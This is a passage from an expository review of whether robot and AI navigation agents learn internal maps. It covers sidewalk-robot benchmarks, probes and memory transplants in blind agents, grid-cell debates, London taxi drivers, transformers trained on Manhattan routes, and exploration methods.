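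Robots can learn from reward alone, despite the 2 percent figure. In *UrbanVerse*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by reinforcement learning, without pretraining on navigation recordings, in 160 simulated street scenes with a waypoint every 5 meters. They built the scenes from 32 city-tour videos filmed around the world. The policy succeeded in 41.9 percent of runs in ten test scenes that artists had designed separately. When trained in 160 scenes assembled from templates instead, the same learning algorithm reached only 9.1 percent. He and colleagues also generated their scenes by rule, which may partly explain their 2 percent figure, though the two groups used different tests.

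Liu and colleagues also trained policies directly in the test scenes, but these succeeded only 26.5 percent of the time because they did badly when the routes changed. For moving along a sidewalk, at least, training in many other places helped more than training in the place itself. The policy trained in the 160 scenes then drove one of Coco's delivery robots on 16 real routes that averaged 25 meters, and succeeded in 77.1 percent of trials. On a longer trip of 337 meters, a person had to intervene twice.

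Other groups have taken similar approaches. The robot in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) learned to follow sidewalks by reinforcement learning in randomly generated streets. *RIWANav* (2026) improves a navigation policy with feedback from a learned model that predicts the outcomes of the robot's actions. Its training still depends on a fixed set of recordings of an expert, so the policy can only learn about actions close to those the expert took.

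Reliability over a whole delivery is a harder problem. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He et al., 2026) compared nine navigation models in simulated streets. The best model, trained on 1,000 hours of data from robots steered remotely by people, failed 0.68 times per 100 meters. At that rate, a typical food delivery of 2 kilometers would need 13.6 human takeovers. Each long route in this test had only one open path, so the failures came from moving along the route, not from choosing it. The models did especially badly around people, averaging a 3.8 percent success rate when pedestrians were using a crosswalk.

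*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) got better results by dividing the work among several systems. A web map supplies written directions. Every two seconds, a general-purpose image-and-text model selects the instruction that applies now, such as crossing the road to the left. A second model draws the path for that instruction on the camera image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the path and avoids obstacles. WayTrace completed 83.3 percent of its runs in a simulation of Zurich's old town, on routes of 152 to 864 meters.

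On four real trips in Zurich, totaling about 2.35 kilometers, the operator had to correct WayTrace twice. That is a much lower rate than in *SidewalkBench*, but it comes from only four routes and a robot with more sensors. The count also excludes a pause when the operator checked for an approaching tram, which WayTrace can't yet react to.

In simulation, Patel and colleagues also closed a street on the planned route. The robot continued past the closed street, requested a new route from the web map and went around the block to its destination. Unlike a courier that had learned the city by driving, WayTrace only had to look up another route, so its detour is not evidence of an internal map.

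## Maps in the memory of agents trained only to reach a goal

A delivery agent's score can't show whether it has an internal map. The Street View agents reached addresses they had never served, but they might have done so by blending what they had learned for nearby addresses. Researchers can also look inside the network, where the memory consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that change as the agent moves, and check whether those numbers encode the layout of the place.

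### How to look for a map in a network

Mirowski and colleagues used probes to look for an agent's position in its network's activity. Researchers can also use a probe to look for a map. They record the activity while the agent moves through many buildings, train the probe to draw each floor plan from it, and test the probe on buildings it wasn't trained on. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the layout, but the agent may not use that information. Some of the probe's accuracy can also come from general patterns it learned in training, such as most rooms being rectangular. A good experiment therefore repeats the test on a network with random weights, led along the same path. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the agent may store a map in a form that the probe can't read.

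In a *memory transplant*, researchers copy one agent's memory into a second agent and see whether the second agent finds its way better. This tests whether the memory is useful for choosing a route, which decoding a floor plan from it does not. However, the second agent has to learn how to use the memory, and it may learn to use information that the first agent ignored.

A *causal intervention* changes an agent's internal activity while it is acting, to test whether its behavior changes as predicted. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers used probes to find the patterns of activity that represented where the agent and the boxes would move next. They then wrote such patterns into the agent's memory in levels that had a shortcut, and the agent planned and followed a longer route.

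Testing a specific prediction like this is more informative than simply damaging the memory. If researchers erase part of an agent's memory and the agent gets lost, that part may have held a map, or the damage may have disrupted something else. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) therefore combines several interventions on a navigating agent. The researchers insert a memory state that should help the agent, then repeat the test after randomizing only the parts of that state that appear important. For comparison, they also set the whole memory to zero.

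### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) applied probes and transplants to agents that could not see, hear or feel. Each agent was a simulated cylinder in a digital copy of a real house. It could move forward 25 centimeters, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. A sensor measured the agent's motion, and these measurements added up without error to its position and heading relative to the start. The goal was a point in the same coordinates, such as 5 meters north and 2 meters west of the start. The agent therefore always had the goal's location, but it was not given the locations of the walls in the way. Its network had no built-in map, only a general-purpose memory of 3,072 numbers that was empty at the start of every trip.

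The reward was more complicated than a point per delivery. The agent earned 2.5 points for stopping within 20 centimeters of the goal and one point for each meter of progress toward it, minus a tiny penalty for each step. On a 10-meter trip, progress was worth 10 points, four times as much as arriving. The simulator measured progress along the shortest walkable route, so the reward depended on where the walls were. Rewarding progress this way made learning easier, but the agent could not use the reward to learn the layout of a new house, because the network never received the reward as an input and the tests had no reward.

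After about 2 billion steps of training in 483 scanned buildings, the agents reached the goal on 95.1 percent of trips in 18 new buildings. Wijmans and colleagues scored the efficiency of each successful trip as the length of the shortest route divided by the distance traveled, and scored failed trips as zero. Efficiency averaged 62.9 percent. An agent that had a depth camera and had trained on a larger set of houses succeeded about as often, with an efficiency of 83 percent.

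For comparison, the researchers tested a simple rule: head straight for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follow it around to the other side. Even when they supplied the direction to turn at each wall, the rule's efficiency was only 46 percent. The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, but they clearly did more than follow this rule.

Without memory, the agents almost always failed. This is only weak evidence of a map, since even following a wall requires an agent to remember its last few moves. But performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent traveled 89 meters on average, so information from hundreds of steps earlier was evidently still useful. The exact number of steps is uncertain because these agents had not trained with a shortened memory. Agents that had trained with memories of up to 256 steps still performed worse than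 those with full memory.

The agents also learned to register collisions, although they had no collision sensor and no reward for detecting collisions. A simple probe of the memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 percent accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96 percent. An agent can infer a collision from its own motion. If it tries to move 25 centimeters and moves only 3, it has probably hit something. Detecting collisions helps a blind agent reach its goal because it can locate walls only by bumping into them. This is different from learning to avoid collisions because they cause harm.

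### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues based their transplant on a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

In the AI version, one blind agent traveled from a start to a goal in a house it had never been in. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second blind agent and gave that agent the same start and goal. The second agent had learned to use such memories in other houses, so anything it knew about the layout of this one had to come from the copied memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the first agent.

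This comparison makes the effect look larger than it was. Second agents that received an empty memory, or one from an untrained network led along the same path, had an efficiency of about 72 percent. The trained memory therefore added about 13 points, not 22. Part of the other 9 points arises because the researchers had to leave out trips on which the first agent never arrived. Without those trips, the first agent would average about 66 percent.

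Thirteen points is still a substantial benefit, and the transplanted memory worked equally well for the return trip from the goal to the start. It is less clear whether the memory contained a map or just a shortened route. In a sample of 216 trips by the first agents, 62 percent included at least one detour into a dead end and back out, and these detours averaged about 8 meters. The second agent gained by skipping them, which requires only a record of the route with the detours removed.

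There is some evidence that the second agent did more than retrace the first agent's path. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent was on average 0.32 meters from the nearest point on that path, and 0.55 meters on the return trip. It sometimes crossed floor the first agent had never touched, for instance by cutting across a room instead of following two of its walls. But these distances are only one or two steps, and the paper gives no equivalent figures for second agents with an empty memory, which would also have strayed from the path.

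A stronger test would send the second agent to a place near the first agent's path but not at either end of it. Couriers normally face this situation, since their next parcel usually goes to a different address. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do not have a *cognitive map* as strictly defined by the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel. An animal with such a map can reach a goal from anywhere in its environment without being told its starting point.

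### Floor plans and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a probe to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a trip, covering the area within 2.5 meters of its path. The decoded plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 percent on average, compared with 12.5 percent for an untrained network. Overlap is the area two plans share divided by the total area they cover together, so two plans of equal size share about half their area at 32.5 percent overlap and less than a quarter at 12.5 percent.

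Some of the plans were right about places the agent had not visited. When the agent had traveled along one wall, the probe often drew a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor. The agent could not sense that second wall, so the probe must have relied partly on what it had learned about houses in general, as the researchers point out. The comparison with the untrained network shows that the trained memory contributed too. It does not show how much of this came from knowledge of the walls and how much from a better record of the path, which would also improve the plans because any place the agent has passed through must be open floor.

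The agent's memory was also selective. Another probe estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and its errors were larger for detours than for the rest of the path. Forgetting detours makes sense for an agent with one goal. But a courier will have other goals, and a dead end it entered by mistake may be the next customer's street. Rewarding an agent for a whole shift of deliveries should give it a reason to remember more, but the experiment could not test this because these agents lost their memory after every trip.

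### One house or many

The same researchers also trained agents in a single house, repeating the experiment with three different houses. These agents' routes were 99 percent efficient on average, and the agents did not develop the habit of following walls. They completed every trip in the house where they had trained but none in other houses.

Wijmans and colleagues changed the coordinates as well as the number of houses. Positions were now relative to a fixed point in the house instead of the start of the trip, so the coordinates always gave the agent its exact location in the house. Training could therefore store the best move for each position and goal in the network's weights, and the agent had little need to remember the current trip. In a different house, the same coordinates would refer to different rooms, so the stored moves would be useless.

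The researchers describe these agents as having memorized the shortest paths. But weights can also hold a map, and an agent could produce near-perfect routes either way. Blocking a doorway would help distinguish the two, much as other researchers have tested models of taxi routes by closing streets.

A courier that works in only one city is much like the agents trained in one house. It might come to know that city extremely well without learning how to get to know another. The agents trained in hundreds of houses knew nothing about a new house in advance, but they had learned to gather useful information as they went.

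The agents that Dhiman and colleagues trained on 1,000 mazes apparently did not learn this, so variety alone does not explain why the blind agents did. The blind agents had exact position readings, frequent reward and no camera, any of which might explain the difference.

### Agents that can see

The evidence for maps is weaker when an agent has a camera, as most robots do. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The plans decoded from the trained network overlapped with the real ones slightly less than those from an untrained network (40.1 percent against 42.9). The trained network did better on a measure that gives open and blocked areas equal weight (61.8 percent against 53.1). The researchers did not consider this convincing evidence either way. The transplant could not settle the question,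 because agents with a camera already took nearly perfect routes, which left little for a transplanted memory to improve.

Agents may build maps only when training offers no easier solution. An agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember where it is. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) reports behavior that fits this explanation. One of its agents received detailed visual input, which probably made the goal easier to pick out, and appeared to search for it by sight instead of following habitual paths past landmarks.

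Alternatively, the agent with the depth camera may have had a kind of map that the probe was not designed to detect. It might have remembered only which rooms connect and relied on the camera for the details. A courier needs this kind of map more than a floor plan, because choosing a route depends mainly on which streets connect. The failed decoding is therefore evidence against the claim that navigation always produces a detailed plan of the surroundings, but it is weaker evidence about whether a courier would learn a street network.

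Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, found some evidence of a map in an agent that could see. They tested a trained policy on a real robot over 262 trips. The robot's memory held elements of the layout around it, information it had gathered while exploring, and fairly precise plans for a limited stretch ahead. Planning over longer stretches was related to the agent's value function. A delivery robot of this kind might plan its way around a parked van but might have to rely on learned values to choose which bridge to cross.

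An agent's activity can also reflect the layout of a whole environment. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined a transformer agent in small grid worlds. The agent's activity showed no spatial order when it had little experience of a world, but came to reflect the arrangement of the squares as it gained more. This happened whether or not the experience included any reward, whereas the blind agents' memory depended on the goal. In tree-shaped mazes, the agent's activity reflected only the coarse structure. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports memory, planning and some encoding of location in agents that forage for resources, but adds that they "do not yet use structured maps".

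### The dispute over grid cells

Some researchers have looked for a more specific sign of a map: units that behave like *grid cells*. These are neurons that each fire when an animal is at any of the points in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. They help mammals with *path integration*, which is keeping track of their position from their own movements. Units with the same pattern in an artificial network might suggest that it had learned the same solution as the brain.

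*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to track the position of a simulated rat in an arena 2.2 meters wide, using only the rat's speed and turning. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units developed hexagonal patterns. The network learned from correct answers rather than from reward. At each step, the training process corrected its output to match the activity of simulated *place cells*, each active around one spot, and of cells that indicate the direction of the head. The hexagonal patterns appeared only when training included a measure such as dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer's units at each step.

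The researchers then built this network into an agent that learned by reinforcement learning to find a goal, while the network still learned from right answers. Each time the agent reached the goal, it stored a copy of the layer's activity there, which it could use to find its way back. When the researchers replaced this copy with activity from another place in the arena, the agent went straight to that place and circled it, although there was no goal there. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored copy hurt the agent's performance more than silencing other units. In separate tests, the researchers opened doors in a maze and the agent took the new shortcuts, which comparison agents without the grid-like layer did not do reliably.

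Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argue in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that grid-like units result from the designers' choices, not from the task of tracking position. They trained more than 11,000 networks on this task, varying the architecture, the training settings and how the correct answers were encoded. Most networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimeters, but few developed grid-like units, even though a single high-scoring unit was enough for a network to count. Regular grids appeared only when the simulated place cells had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack. The spacing of the grid also depended on the width of the peak, which the programmer chooses.

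Several rebuttals followed on both sides. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) take a middle position in their review of the dispute, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They conclude that networks reliably develop grid cells if they have to track position, encode it well and satisfy biological constraints such as low firing rates, although the exact conditions remain unclear. They also mention a concern that the units found by Banino and colleagues are no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. In some later networks, units with striped patterns seem to track position, and the networks can function without their grid-like units. Grid-like activity is also not specific to space, since Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found it in networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

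The experiment with the substituted goal does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because the agent used the stored activity as an address whatever pattern the individual units formed. Researchers could run a similar test on a delivery agent by replacing its internal code for one customer's door with the code for another. An agent with a map should then drive to the second door by a sensible route, even from a street where it had never received an order for that address.

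## Which journeys teach the map

A courier that always takes the quickest route sees little of the rest of the city. It never finds out where the other streets lead, although it may need one of them when a bridge closes. Efficient driving could therefore deprive an agent of the experience it needs to build a map. Studies of rats, taxi drivers and neural networks provide evidence about which journeys teach a layout.

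### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that the third group performed as well as the first on day 12. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had learned the layout during the days without food but did not use that knowledge until they had something to gain. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

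An agent that learned only by temporal-difference updates would not behave like this. On the earlier street with four junctions, ten days without a customer would leave every estimate at 0, and the first delivery, on day 11, would raise only the estimate for the last junction. The rats caught up after a single meal, so they must have stored something about the maze besides how much food to expect.

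But the rats had advantages that a delivery agent lacks. Rats explore unfamiliar places on their own, and leaving the maze at the end of a run may have been a small reward. An agent that earns points only for deliveries has no reason to explore unless its designer provides one.

### Taxi drivers, bus drivers and satellite navigation

Trainee taxi drivers in London have to learn about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station before they can get a license. Learning "the Knowledge", as it is known, usually takes three to four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, followed 79 trainees. At the start, they found no difference on memory tests or brain scans between those who would qualify and those who would not. By the end, the 39 successful trainees they retested had more gray matter in the posterior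 hippocampus, part of a brain region important for spatial memory. The 20 unsuccessful trainees who came back for testing showed no such growth. They had studied for about 17 hours a week, compared with 35 for those who qualified.

Both groups of trainees did better than other people at judging how close London landmarks are to each other. People can evidently gain spatial knowledge without a change that a scan detects, so brain volume is a poor measure of whether someone has a map. In the general population, its relationship to navigation ability is unclear, according to *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?*

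A comparison with bus drivers is closer to the delivery example. The bus drivers in *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006) had similar driving experience and stress levels to the taxi drivers but kept to a limited set of routes. The taxi drivers had more gray matter toward the back of the hippocampus, and it increased with years of experience only among them. Taxi drivers also know London better and find their way around it better, as *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* notes in its review of earlier work. This fits the earlier calculation that a fixed round should favor memorized routes and orders all over the city should favor a map. The comparison is not a clean test, though, because examiners reward taxi drivers for knowing the streets before they carry any passengers, and fares alone might not have taught them as much.

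London taxi drivers' knowledge of the city also affects how they plan. Most people work out a route street by street, but the drivers consider the whole network and settle the most important junctions first, according to researchers at the University of York. A driver who knew only separate routes could not plan this way.

Satellite navigation removes much of the need for such knowledge by finding the driver's position, planning the route and announcing each turn. Users may then follow it passively and explore less, as *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load* explains. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. When they retested 13 of the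 drivers three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. That is a very small group, and heavy users may differ from other drivers in ways that also affect memory. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, note that little research exists on the question.

The same problem can arise for a delivery agent even if it loses no ability. If a web map supplies every turn, knowing the streets adds little to the agent's reward. A set of good routes stored in the agent's own network might have a similar effect, because the agent could make its deliveries without an internal map of the city.

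### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa and colleagues tested how much of a city a network learns from different kinds of journey. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated three sets of routes between such points. The first set contained shortest routes. For the second, they changed the street lengths at random, roughly as traffic might, and found the shortest routes on the altered maps. The third contained random walks through the streets.

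Each journey became a line of text that gave the origin, the destination and then a series of compass directions, such as north or southwest. The researchers trained transformers from scratch to predict the next item, or *token*, in each line, and never gave them a street map.

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time for pairs of places it had never seen together. It would have been an almost perfect courier in a city where nothing ever went wrong.

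The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn with a small probability, and the network had to continue from the taxi's new position. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. With detours at 1 percent of turns, the share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 percent. On a trip of 40 turns, the chance of at least one detour is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33 percent. The 30-point fall therefore suggests that the network failed on most trips that included a detour.

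The network trained on random walks still produced valid trips 99 percent of the time. With detours at half of all turns, 97 percent of its trips were valid, compared with none of the shortest-route network's. However, random walks are full of odd turns, so this network was used to detours, and its success does not establish that it had a map.

### The compression and distinction tests

A network can also predict legal turns without tracking its location. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that always rates all seven columns as equally good will propose a legal move on more than 99 percent of boards, even though it keeps no record of the game. Predicting legal turns in a city is a weak test for a similar reason, since many corners offer the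 same choice of turns.

The researchers therefore tested longer series of turns. Their *compression test* compares two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. How the taxi got there doesn't affect where it can go next, so the same series of turns are possible after both routes. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after each route. It accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent.

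The *distinction test* compares two different situations, such as two corners with the same destination. Some series of turns will be possible from one but not the other. The test measures how many of these series the network recognizes, and how many of the differences the network implies are real.

The shortest-route network did badly on both tests. It scored 0.10 out of 1 for compression and recognized 20 percent of the telling series. The random-walk network recognized nearly all of them, but its compression score was only 0.50. It could tell different corners apart but often failed to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent.

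Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They collected its directions for 6,400 pairs of places and traced them on the real street plan, adding a street only when the directions could not be followed without one. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. As a check, they drew another map from correct directions with random errors added at the network's own error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, and that its errors were not just occasional slips in using a good map.

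### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by looking inside the same network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over visits in the training routes. For each new visit, they then checked which average the activity was closest to. For 99.6 percent of intersections, the closest average was the correct one on at least 90 percent of new visits.

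The network's activity also contained information about the streets. The researchers trained probes to predict which intersection the taxi would reach after each possible move, and tested them on intersections excluded from the probes' training. The probes were right for 89.2 percent of legal moves, including moves the taxi did not make on that trip. A map would provide this information about the alternatives, unlike a list of memorized routes.

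To check that the network used its record of where the taxi was, Beckmann and colleagues carried out an intervention they call *teleportation*. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi arrived at X, they changed the network's activity $h$ like this:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_X$ and $u_T$ are the patterns of activity for the two intersections, measured as differences from the overall average. If the network uses these patterns to locate the taxi, it should now choose the move that would be right from T. It did so in 93 percent of 200 sampled cases. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8 percent of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

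The network had a mechanism, separate from its map, for choosing which way to go. The researchers grouped the taxi's positions by the direction of the destination and found that two dimensions of the network's activity worked like a compass. Setting this *goal compass* to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves more than 99 percent of the time but mostly failed to arrive. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, its success rate fell from 94 to 23 percent.

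The network's main weakness was tracking the taxi's position, which it did partly by updating a record of recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased that record on trips of about 30 moves, they could decode the current position only 14.8 percent of the time, instead of 99.8 percent. The network also represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the network may output a turn that exists only there. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, though, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns.

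The signal weakened on trips unlike those in training. The training trips typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map started 32 moves away. Positions at least 60 moves into a trip and still at least 20 from the destination were almost absent from training. They made up 5.4 percent of the positions in a new set of such long trips but 57.4 percent of the failures in which the taxi left the street network.

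This also explains why the test with random errors was misleading. When a network mistakes one corner for another, its errors cluster late in long trips and can match the exits of the wrong corner.

The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of routes to the same corner fixed and moved only the destination. The score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the network's activity almost always identified the right corner after both routes. The network can therefore score low because it gets lost on the long trip ahead, even if it recognized the corner.

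Finally, the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move. On ordinary long trips, this raised the share that stayed on real streets from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, preventing about two-thirds of the failures. In a harsh detour test, which forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Either something else also goes wrong after detours or the added signal was an imperfect repair. Vafa and colleagues were still right that the network would be an unreliable driver, but a bad map does not seem to be the reason.

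### What the shortest routes left out

The same methods found much less of a map in the networks trained on efficient routes. In this table, the detour and compression results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last three rows come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes on altered maps | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training set | 0.12 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
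| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection decoded | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

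All three networks could judge direction fairly well, even the worst of them, since a random guess would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. But the two trained on efficient routes had learned little of the street map.

The 12.7 percent figure somewhat understates what the shortest-route network contained. A probe trained to find the current intersection was correct on 92.3 percent of visits, compared with 53.9 percent for the method based on averages. The network's activity therefore usually contained the position, but in a form that varied from trip to trip.

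It also had less influence on what the network did. In the teleportation test, changing the position produced the predicted move in only 26.8 percent of cases, up from 3.8 percent without the change. In the networks trained on random walks, the figure was above 80 percent. The shortest-route network seems to have learned to follow efficient routes without forming a record of each corner that it could use on any trip.

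### More data or better journeys

The random-walk network had about 40 times as much training data as the shortest-route network, which could explain the difference by itself. A smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues trained on random walks and measured during training allows a rough comparison. After about 0.1 billion tokens (1,500 updates), the method based on averages reached the 90 percent standard for only 8.8 percent of intersections, and after about 0.2 billion (3,000 updates), it did so for 21.8 percent. The shortest-route network reached 12.7 percent after 0.12 billion tokens, which is about what one would expect from so little data, whatever the routes.

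The same explanation doesn't work for the routes on altered maps. The smaller random-walk network reached 95.1 percent after about 2 billion tokens. The network trained on altered maps processed 8.4 billion tokens, in five passes through 1.7 billion, but reached only 17.1 percent. The large random-walk network was the same size as the altered-map network and processed fewer tokens, since it went through its 4.7 billion only once. This comparison is good evidence that the kind of journey matters.

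The reason may be that on an efficient route, the destination and the last few turns often reveal the next one. On a random walk they reveal much less, so the network can improve its predictions mainly by learning which exits each corner has, which requires it to identify the corner it is at. Efficient routes probably also run mostly along the avenues, so a network trained on them would rarely visit the side streets. Both problems would affect a courier that had learned to drive efficiently.

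These networks learned to imitate the journeys in their training data, without any reward, and the shortest-route network had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. A reinforcement learning agent starts by driving more or less at random, makes thousands of wrong turns, and gets more reward if it recovers from them. Its experience is closer to the random walks at first and resembles the shortest routes only later, so it might build a map before it becomes efficient.

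A network that has learned from wandering can also become an efficient driver with a small change. The random-walk network originally took routes 3.7 times as long as necessary, because it imitated the wandering in its training data. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its activity that affected how much it wandered. When they adjusted the activity along this direction at every move, the routes that ended at the destination were only 1.26 times as long as the shortest, although the share of trips that ended there fell from 94.7 to 88.6 percent. Similarly, the rats on day 12 already knew the maze and only had to start using what they knew. Beckmann and colleagues made the adjustment by hand, however, so it is not yet known whether training with a delivery reward would produce the same change.

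### Forgetting what the usual route doesn't need

An agent could also learn something useful while it explores and lose it once it settles on a good route. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that this happens to agents trained by reward. In its main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It earns 1 point for the right goal and loses 1 for the wrong one and 0.1 for every step.

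Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after one color and the lower path after the other, it can forget the signal on the way to the goal, even though the task seems to require remembering it. It can tell the color from the path it is on. This fails if something moves the agent to the other path. In a test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze made the agent slip across, and it could no longer choose the right goal.

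They call the problem *policy confounding*, because the agent's own policy creates a misleading correlation. On its usual paths, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so arriving there always earns 1 point and the agent learns that the green goal is good regardless of the signal. If something else puts it there, the signal is equally likely to have been either color, and the expected reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$.

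A courier could make the same mistake. Suppose it sees the address only at the depot and always takes the east bridge to the hospital and the west bridge to the station. It can then forget where the parcel is going once it has crossed the river. If a closure sends it over the west bridge instead of the east, it may deliver the hospital's parcel to the station.

Another of the tasks is even closer to a road closure. The agent could see both its row and its column in a small grid, but its best route stayed in the top row, so it learned to ignore the row and failed when a diversion sign sent it through the bottom one. The blind agents described earlier similarly kept a poorer record of their detours than of the rest of their path.

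Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the agent's latest experience, at first improved on both the original tasks and the altered versions, then got worse at the altered versions as they settled on one route. Agents trained with DQN, which stores older experience and keeps learning from it, did well on both long after they had found the best route. But when the researchers cut the store in the colored-goal task from the last 100,000 steps to the last 10,000, these agents also got worse at the altered versions, because the store soon contained little except the usual route.

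All of these tasks used tiny grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much the problem matters in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies with evidence of the problem. The experiments suggest that early wandering might not give the delivery agent a lasting map unless the training method keeps using that experience after the agent has become efficient.

### Paying an agent to explore

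A designer can also keep the agent's experience varied by making it act at random some of the time. Suau and colleagues found that taking random actions 10 percent of the time could prevent the decline in DQN agents with the small store. For PPO agents, replacing 20 percent of actions with random ones did the same in the colored-goal task. Random actions were not enough in a task where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. A van that turns at random one time in ten also arrives late and may drive somewhere dangerous.

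A *curiosity bonus* encourages exploration more selectively by adding a small reward for places the agent has rarely visited or events it predicted badly. One common form adds $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ each time the agent enters a place, where $N is the number of visits so far, including this one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the agent earns 0.1 points for its first visit to a street and 0.01 for its hundredth.

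Suppose the next delivery is 20 minutes away and the discount factor is 0.99 per minute, as in the first section. A five-minute detour lowers the value of that delivery by about 0.04 points, from 0.82 to 0.78. Ignoring the delay to later parcels, the detour is worth making for a new street but not for one the van has driven a hundred times. The agent would therefore explore a lot at first and gradually shift to making deliveries.

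Such a bonus rewards the agent for visiting streets, not for remembering where they lead, so a map would still be an instrumental competence, though it would no longer come from the delivery reward alone. Bonuses can also fail. An agent rewarded for bad predictions may stop to watch a busy crossing, which it can never learn to predict. The coins in the Street View courier task did not help.

### Predicting what comes next

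An agent can also learn more from each journey if it trains to predict what will happen next, in addition to learning from reward. Prediction gives it something to learn from on every street, even on a trip without a delivery. Heading prediction in the courier task was a simple exercise of this general kind, and it raised the agents' scores.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tested a more general version on the Manhattan random walks. They borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, where some agents learn by predicting their own future internal states. Along with the next turn, their network had to make its internal state predictable. A small second network received the current state $h_t$ and the next turn $x_{t+1}$, and had to predict the next state:

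$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so it doesn't have to gather the relevant information into a single state. The extra task encourages it to do so, because the second network receives only the current state. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, the state must contain everything in the journey so far that helps to predict the rest of it. For a taxi, that means the current corner and the destination, but not the route taken so far.

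Using the same routes, this method produced 98.7 percent valid trips, compared with 97.0 percent for ordinary next-turn prediction, and raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. When random detours replaced 75 percent of turns, it raised valid trips from 85 to 95 percent. Training a network to predict several turns ahead did equally well in the detour test but did not improve the compression score.

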